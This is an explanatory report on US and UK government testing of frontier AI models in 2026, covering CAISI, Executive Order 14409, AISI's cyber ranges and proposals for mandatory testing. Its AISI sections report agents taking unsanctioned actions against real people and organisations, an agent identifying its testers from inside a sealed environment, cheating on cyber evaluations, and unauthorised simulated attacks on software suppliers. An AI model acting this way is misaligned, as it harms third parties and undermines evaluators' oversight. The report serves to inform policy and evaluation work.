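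By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among the five. CAISI says the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. It also says they encourage "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide what to change if a test goes badly.

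Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed. If a protected model refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure what an attacker would gain by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights. Testers also need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about its safeguards, so a test of raw ability would not have settled it.

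CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The taskforce lets evaluators from across government join CAISI's tests and comment on them. This helps CAISI, a civilian standards body, judge, for example, whether a model's hacking skills would matter in a real operation.

NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI when agencies buy it. The government can reject a product that tests badly without a new law. The developer would lose federal sales, but everyone else could still buy the model.

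### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. On 1 May it published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026), which covers tests it ran in April on the Chinese open-weight model. CAISI tested the model on benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in cybersecurity, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, and compared it with frontier models.

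Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports NIST's finding that the model performed about as well as the best models had eight months earlier. The eight-month figure combines five fields. A model could trail by a year in mathematics but by only a few months in hacking, and an official worried about cyberattacks would need the hacking figure.

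Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. That isn't directly comparable with CAISI's eight-month estimate, because CAISI tested a single model and each group used its own benchmarks. But a regulator who held back a closed model would plan very differently for a four-month lead than for an eight-month one.

DeepSeek had already published the weights, so CAISI's evaluation could inform buyers and officials but could not change the product. CAISI has more influence before a release. For example, it tested the classifier that Anthropic built for Fable 5 before the model returned.

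The public sees little of that work. In the week of Fable 5's launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government. But outsiders could no longer check whether the government treated different developers' models alike.

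### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to set up a test and a process for using it.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, but doesn't need their agreement. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

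Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days. They can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to *other trusted partners*, which may be weeks before the public launch. Press reports often describe them as a period before public release. A developer that releases in stages could give officials more than 30 days before the public gets the model. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. The shorter period helps developers, who lose sales and perhaps their lead while a finished model waits, but it limits testers to what they can learn in a month.

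The test covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the definition, although CAISI tests for that risk under its own agreements. The order doesn't mention CAISI and provides only for the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director. Some officials told the Journal that the order had given a new group CAISI's existing job.

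Section 3 ends with the provision that nothing in it should "be construed to authorize" a compulsory licence or permit for new models. This means only that the section creates no licensing power, and section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. The wording is therefore narrower than a ban on such requirements, although a White House official later cited the order as barring them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used export law to demand a licence for Fable 5. That demand did not contradict the text of the order, whether or not it was justified under export law.

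Officials have sensible reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. If the problems were public, they could end up in developers' training data, and models would score well without being any more capable. The problems might also reveal which weaknesses American intelligence agencies know how to exploit. But neither reason requires officials to conceal how the process works, just as an exam board can publish its syllabus and marking rules while keeping the questions secret.

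### Government-approved customers

The White House was trying to influence access to models before the order. On 30 April 2026 it told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, according to Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reports cited in AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The government went further with OpenAI in June.

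OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

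OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. It told Fortune (2026) that it sent names to the government and the government gave feedback. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It went along with the request because it considered this the fastest route to a wider launch. It also said publicly that the process should not become the default, because it kept good tools from cyber defenders, among others.

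CAISI carried out further tests while the restrictions were in force, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved a public launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release. OpenAI launched publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

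The official was probably right about the law, because no published order stopped OpenAI from selling GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best models offline, and it waited 13 days, until officials were satisfied, to open general access. During that time, the government in practice controlled a deployment gate.

CAISI's results stayed private, so outsiders can't tell what the delay achieved. OpenAI had already used 700,000 chip-hours to run automated attacks on its own safeguards, and it planned to use the two weeks for more human testing. CAISI may have made the public safer by finding a flaw that OpenAI then fixed, or it may have found nothing, in which case thousands of businesses waited two weeks for reassuring results that they couldn't read.

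In July the government's role in choosing customers seemed to be growing. The administration launched a programme called Gold Eagle on 14 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Administration launched Gold Eagle Initiative*). Three days later, CNBC reported that companies would need the government's agreement before giving any partner early access to a new model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says the requirement applied to the partner lists for Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos, and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. Quartz (2026) reports a denial from a White House official in almost the same words as the one about GPT-5.6.

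Executive Order 14409 gives little support for such a veto. The section behind Gold Eagle describes a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and does not mention approving customers. Section 3 invites developers to "collaborate" on choosing trusted partners. CNBC relied on unnamed people, and it is unclear whether government sign-off ever became routine, but what happened with GPT-5.6 makes the report believable.

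Choosing customers is in some ways a greater power than delaying a launch. Only banks with early access to a strong cyber model can use it to repair their systems before criminals get a similar tool. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but the order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so an improper choice would be difficult to prove.

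### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The White House did not plan to publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order makes the benchmark classified but does not specify whether the framework should be public or secret.

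Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or were briefed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. One source said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it for up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it.

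Axios reported that the developer's own employees would also have limited access to the model during that time. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, but only modestly, because staff may have used the model for months before the review begins.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Their developers avoid a month's delay, but some fear that cautious customers will prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed. The omission is odd for a national security policy, since American officials worry a great deal about open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But those companies probably would not give the NSA an unreleased model for a month even if the framework covered open models.

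Think tanks across the political spectrum criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress also described it as licensing in effect. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country couldn't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

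On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order's design. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake.

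The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on money from developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would keep the final decision. This would probably catch technical errors and let a hospital or a bank see how to qualify. It would protect less against political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and already pays many of them.

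By early December 2026 the framework still appeared to be unpublished, and the administration's public effort had moved to the voluntary accord of 29 September. When officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December, CNA reported a White House statement about audits and internal controls. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the accord as a turn from government scrutiny towards what Trump called "self-policing". A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

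CAISI has continued to issue guidance in the meantime, including ten voluntary practices, published with the NSA and CISA, for developers whose AI agents do something harmful during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, notifying the government and confirming that the agents are contained before letting them resume work.

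### Requests without rules

The GPT-5.6 case shows that a voluntary process can delay a release without an open threat. Even a polite government request is hard for developers to refuse, because they have more at stake than export licences. They also sell to federal agencies and want officials' goodwill when Congress writes rules for the industry.

Working this way has some advantages. AI abilities change faster than Congress passes laws, and a fixed legal threshold might be out of date within a year. Officials who talk to a developer's engineers every day can adjust their demands to each model. GPT-5.6 reached the public in under two weeks, and OpenAI lost far less than Anthropic did in June. OpenAI also had time to prepare its customers, while Anthropic's customers lost access to both models in one evening.

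But the method works only while developers believe refusing would hurt them. It also does little about a company that never contacts the government, because the order leaves it to developers to ask whether a model is covered.

As with the export order, even a cooperative developer has no rule to follow, so it can't plan a launch date or decide early in training to build stronger safeguards. Officials can ask for another week, another test or a shorter customer list without explaining why the last answer was insufficient. They could also approve a dangerous model from a company they liked, and nobody outside would know which test they had ignored.

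A company refused a formal licence can ask a court to review the refusal. OpenAI would have had trouble doing that in June, because the White House says it neither required nor granted permission, so a judge might have found no decision to review. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. OpenAI could complain publicly, which it did, or launch anyway.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process" when it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6.

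### Ten tests at once

A clear rule would still need enough people to apply it. If every new frontier model had to go through a 30-day test and ten models arrived each month, ten tests would be running at any moment. With the 90 days in the earlier draft, there would be thirty.

Ten is a high figure but not a far-fetched one. Between 9 June and 21 July 2026, developers released or announced at least seven notable models:

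- Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic
- GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna from OpenAI
- 3.5 Flash Cyber from Google
- Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI

That is about five a month from only four developers. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek would add to the total in a busy month.

CAISI's funding gives a rough idea of how many testers it could employ. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress's spending agreement for 2026 gave NIST $1.85 billion, including up to $10 million to expand its AI work through CAISI. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. With ten tests running at once, each would have four people to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the safeguards. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the 700,000 chip-hours that OpenAI used to attack its own safeguards would cost $2.1 million,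 more than a fifth of the $10 million.

CAISI's past pace also suggests that developers would face long waits. Its first agreements with developers date from 2024, so 40 evaluations by May 2026 is roughly two a month. If five models arrived each month and CAISI finished two, the backlog would grow by three a month. After six months, 18 models would be waiting, and a developer joining the queue would wait about nine months, longer than CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier.

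A backlog like that could form, and delay harmless models, only if tests were compulsory. Under the June order, the government's access ends after 30 days at most, and the developer can then release the model even if testing is unfinished. Overworked testers would therefore let untested models through under this voluntary system.

Testers could reduce the load in several ways. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so one test of raw ability would cover both, and only the safeguards would need separate work. A quick automated benchmark could identify the models that need a full test. If two in ten did, 20 of the same 40 people could work on each. The classified threshold in the order could do this screening for cyber abilities. The NSA also has its own expert staff.

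CAISI can also borrow staff and computing power from developers, as it did when OpenAI sent engineers to Washington and Anthropic promised both. This speeds up the work, but testers who rely on a developer's engineers to run the model may struggle to notice what those engineers leave out. Enough independent testers would cost little by federal standards. A team of 100 would cost about $25 million a year on the same assumptions, or 1.4% of NIST's budget. Hiring them may be harder, since the people best qualified to test a frontier model can usually earn far more at the company that built it.

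## Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government spends far more than the American one on testing frontier models. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets about $80 million. But AISI has no authority over developers, and most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies.

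### Mandate, staff and access

The government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the research job of gathering evidence on the risks of the most advanced AI, so that ministers were not caught off guard, and building technical tools that regulators could use. In October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had more than a hundred technical experts. That month the government promised it a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

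AISI cannot block a model or make a company hand one over, and it does not certify models as safe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. AISI isn't asking for that change. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to help the industry agree on good practice.

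Developers give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) their models before release under voluntary agreements. AISI concentrates on models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones. Its teams test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and study how well models can act on their own or influence people. AISI argues that, as a state body, it can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack.

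A separate AISI team attacks models' safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives figures for 22 models, which AISI did not name. More than 1.8 million attempts produced over 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable. This supports Anthropic's argument in June, since a rule barring any model with a known jailbreak would have barred all 22.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

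AISI's best-known test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In older tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit one weakness at a time. A real intruder has to combine dozens of such steps across many machines, so AISI built a range called The Last Ones to measure how well models can do this. It simulates a company's network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

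In April 2026, AISI tested a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

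Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The results improved within weeks. Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Tokenfeed is an anonymous site, so its exact figures deserve some caution, but they fit AISI's report that month that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend for cyber ability. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of AISI's ranges.

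### Using the score to decide on a release

A success on the range is strong evidence of ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that has completed a task can do at least that much. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of failing ten times in a row. An official who cleared every model that scored zero out of ten would therefore clear this one about a third of the time.

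Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By a standard statistical method, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. Even the jump from 3 to 6 successes might be luck, because if both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true rate of 45%, a gap of three or more would still appear in about a quarter of comparisons. The average number of steps completed adds information, because a run that fails at step 30 raises it more than one that fails at step 5.

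A low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

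The score also measures only the model's ability. To decide on a release, an executive or regulator would need to know how well the safeguards hold up, who will get access, and whether attackers can already get similar help from another model. AISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 helps answer the last question. But it doesn't set a score at which a developer should hold a model back, and AISI published it after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

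### The test that lasted one use

AISI responded by building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weaknesses that lead to the goal. Its protections include encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors each machine for intrusions. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must get administrator control of a fictional company's research systems.

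AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

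The test was easier than AISI had intended. A configuration error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer defences. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection that didn't work properly in the simulation, and no human team was watching for intruders. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

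AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. The models can probably do more than they showed on this network, but many real networks have defences that this one lacked.

The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. A regulator that wrote a particular range into a release rule would have the same problem. Once every new model passes, the test can't distinguish a slightly better attacker from a much better one, and the regulator needs a replacement before the next launch.

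### Effects on products and releases

There is good evidence that AISI finds flaws, but much less evidence of what developers do about them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. That count doesn't show how many the developers fixed or whether any fix delayed a launch. There appears to be no public case in which AISI's findings stopped a release.

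The Zero Energy results are the most recent chance to look for an effect. OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra to the public about two weeks before AISI published them. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports OpenAI's explanation that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted wider access. OpenAI's account is the only evidence for this, and the company didn't say that AISI's tests had led to the safeguards. It may have planned them anyway, since it already restricted cyber help in earlier models.

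On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI said the same day that it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, but attributed the decision to its own tests of the newer model. Nobody has shown that AISI's work contributed to the decision.

AISI has had a clearer effect outside the developers. It shared the Zero Energy findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he warned on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". When AISI published them, the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their cyber risks. Defenders can act on such a warning even when AISI has no authority over the model, though a warning before launch would give them more time.

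### The loss of access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved American organisations only, and did not supply it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US government's June export order, which covered foreign nationals everywhere, had already shown how easily British testers could lose access.

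The Financial Times was the first to report that Anthropic had denied Britain access to a new AI model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* relays its report that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic was acting at the US government's request. Anthropic declined to comment on that report, but had said the previous week that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as fast as possible. The British government had anticipated the risk of losing access to the newest models, and in August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what that would mean.

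De Zoete replied to the concerns by writing to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled out AISI. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and was in daily contact with developers. That was a fair answer to the claim that AISI had lost all access, but it was less reassuring about Anthropic, because AISI learns little about one company's model by testing another's.

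On 24 September Politico reported a wider restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. According to Mint, a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as the policy for "every new frontier model".

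The Americans had a defensible reason for going first. A model that can find flaws in government software is sensitive, and a short head start would let American agencies fix some of those flaws. But if the US review ends on launch day, AISI gets the model at the same time as the public, and anything it finds will come too late to influence the release.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Narayan, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico report to the Telegraph report. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, more than three weeks before the Politico report.

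Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever supplied Mythos 5.1. AISI's early test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that access to OpenAI's models resumed. Narayan was confident that AISI could test the newest models, but he admitted that a country using other people's technology can't assume such access will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

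### Running dangerous models with safeguards off

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the developers' safeguards switched off, as CAISI often does. It gave the models attack tools and told them to break in. A model with attack tools and no safeguards is far more dangerous than the product a customer buys, and the tester has to keep it contained.

During AISI's own cyber tests in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions online against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that, with the NCSC's help, the institute has since tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, though some security work was unfinished.

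Each of these measures has a drawback. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Without it, a model can't look up a recent vulnerability or download a tool, so the test may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model. Live monitoring avoids this problem but needs skilled staff throughout each run, and GPT-6 Astra typically took almost 43 hours to solve Zero Energy.

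Containing a model also means controlling what it can find out. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent in a sealed test environment on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and one operator's identity, and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. A model that knows who is testing it might behave better than it would with an ordinary user. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless staff read the records of each run, a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have.

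GPT-6 Astra came out at the beginning of September, while AISI's highest-risk evaluations were paused, so AISI probably ran fewer kinds of tests on it than usual before release. OpenAI could launch anyway because AISI has no veto. If AISI's approval had been compulsory, an accident in its laboratory could have delayed every developer for weeks. A second approved tester would reduce that problem, but then another organisation would also be running unprotected models.

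### Legal powers for a country with few developers

Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to give it to AISI first. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic. In September the obstacle was a request from the US government, so a British law would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments. A company with most of its staff and assets in the United States would probably have obeyed Washington. It could also have avoided the British duty by not launching in Britain.

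That would disadvantage both the developer and British customers. The NCSC wants organisations to strengthen their defences quickly, and frontier models can help them do it. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said two government pilots had used such models to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. The power to bar a model from a market gives a government more influence over developers when that market is large.

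Legal powers would be more useful when Washington had no objection and a developer was merely reluctant. A law could guarantee AISI a minimum period for its tests and a version of the model without safeguards. AISI would no longer have to worry that a developer might respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. But developers now volunteer engineers and information that would be hard to specify in a law, and a company under compulsion might supply only what its lawyers said it had to.

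AISI doesn't need anyone's permission to test open-weight models. In July 2026 it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. In a separate study, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. British testers can therefore usually learn within a year what a closed model could do by testing an open one, but too late to influence the closed model's release.

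The government has promised laws on some AI risks but has not proposed a compulsory test. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. These would apply after something had gone wrong. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

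Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. It could research ways to verify what AI developers do and help British testing companies qualify for government contracts. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, UnHerd writer Tom Ough suggests that Britain could build on open-weight models and greatly expand its data centres. This would be more expensive and would take years to give Britain more bargaining power. In the meantime, AISI would still need American companies' cooperation for the strongest models.

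Burnham hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes four principles for it, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. If the United States signed the compact and honoured that principle, AISI would have a firmer claim to early access than a British law could give it. But Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Without American agreement, Britain and other countries with testing institutes could still make the same access a condition of selling in all of their markets. A developer would find that harder to refuse than a demand from Britain alone.

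## Proposals for a compulsory test in the United States

CAISI and AISI test frontier models only when developers agree, and neither can stop a release. The June 2026 order created no power to demand a licence, so a compulsory American test would need an act of Congress. None of the three proposals that have come closest to such a test would require a new model to pass a government test before release.

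The first proposal is a blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published at the start of June 2026. Khan (2026) went through it clause by clause in a paper of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The second is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The third is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026.

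| | OpenAI's blueprint | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | The Energy Department | The developer, with licensed private verifiers reviewing the largest companies |
| What triggers it | Being among the most capable models | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending thresholds for the heavier duties |
| Who can block a release | Nobody | Nobody, if the developer cooperates | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
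| If the tester is late | The developer may release | Release doesn't depend on a result | Release doesn't depend on a result |
| Penalty | Unspecified | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI first, with a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough experts and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish what CAISI found and how it responded. The law would also set a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

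Khan objects that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission "is not really a gate". She compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. The deadline weakens the duty most when CAISI is busiest, and the 30-day limit in the June order has the same effect.

A developer that ignored a bad result would risk immediate embarrassment and later lawsuits. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. She sees some merit in the design because it doesn't put a single government censor between a company and the public. She proposes either funding CAISI in line with the number of models it must test, or having a missed deadline trigger a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

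An earlier draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI about $100 million a year, ten times its present funding. Khan expects salaries to be a bigger constraint than computing. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones, but there is no agreed way to measure either. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it would test.

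The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress passed the override first, those laws would stop applying years before CAISI was ready to run the federal test.

OpenAI has continued to ask for legislation. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the rules OpenAI requested in September. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that stronger federal testing would help prevent harm, whereas current policy relies mainly on accountability after harm occurs. Under the June blueprint, however, a test could prevent harm only if the developer chose to act on the result.

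Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan. Khan describes it as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests. Such a regime would be an independent gate. Both the plan and the blueprint are company proposals, not bills.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

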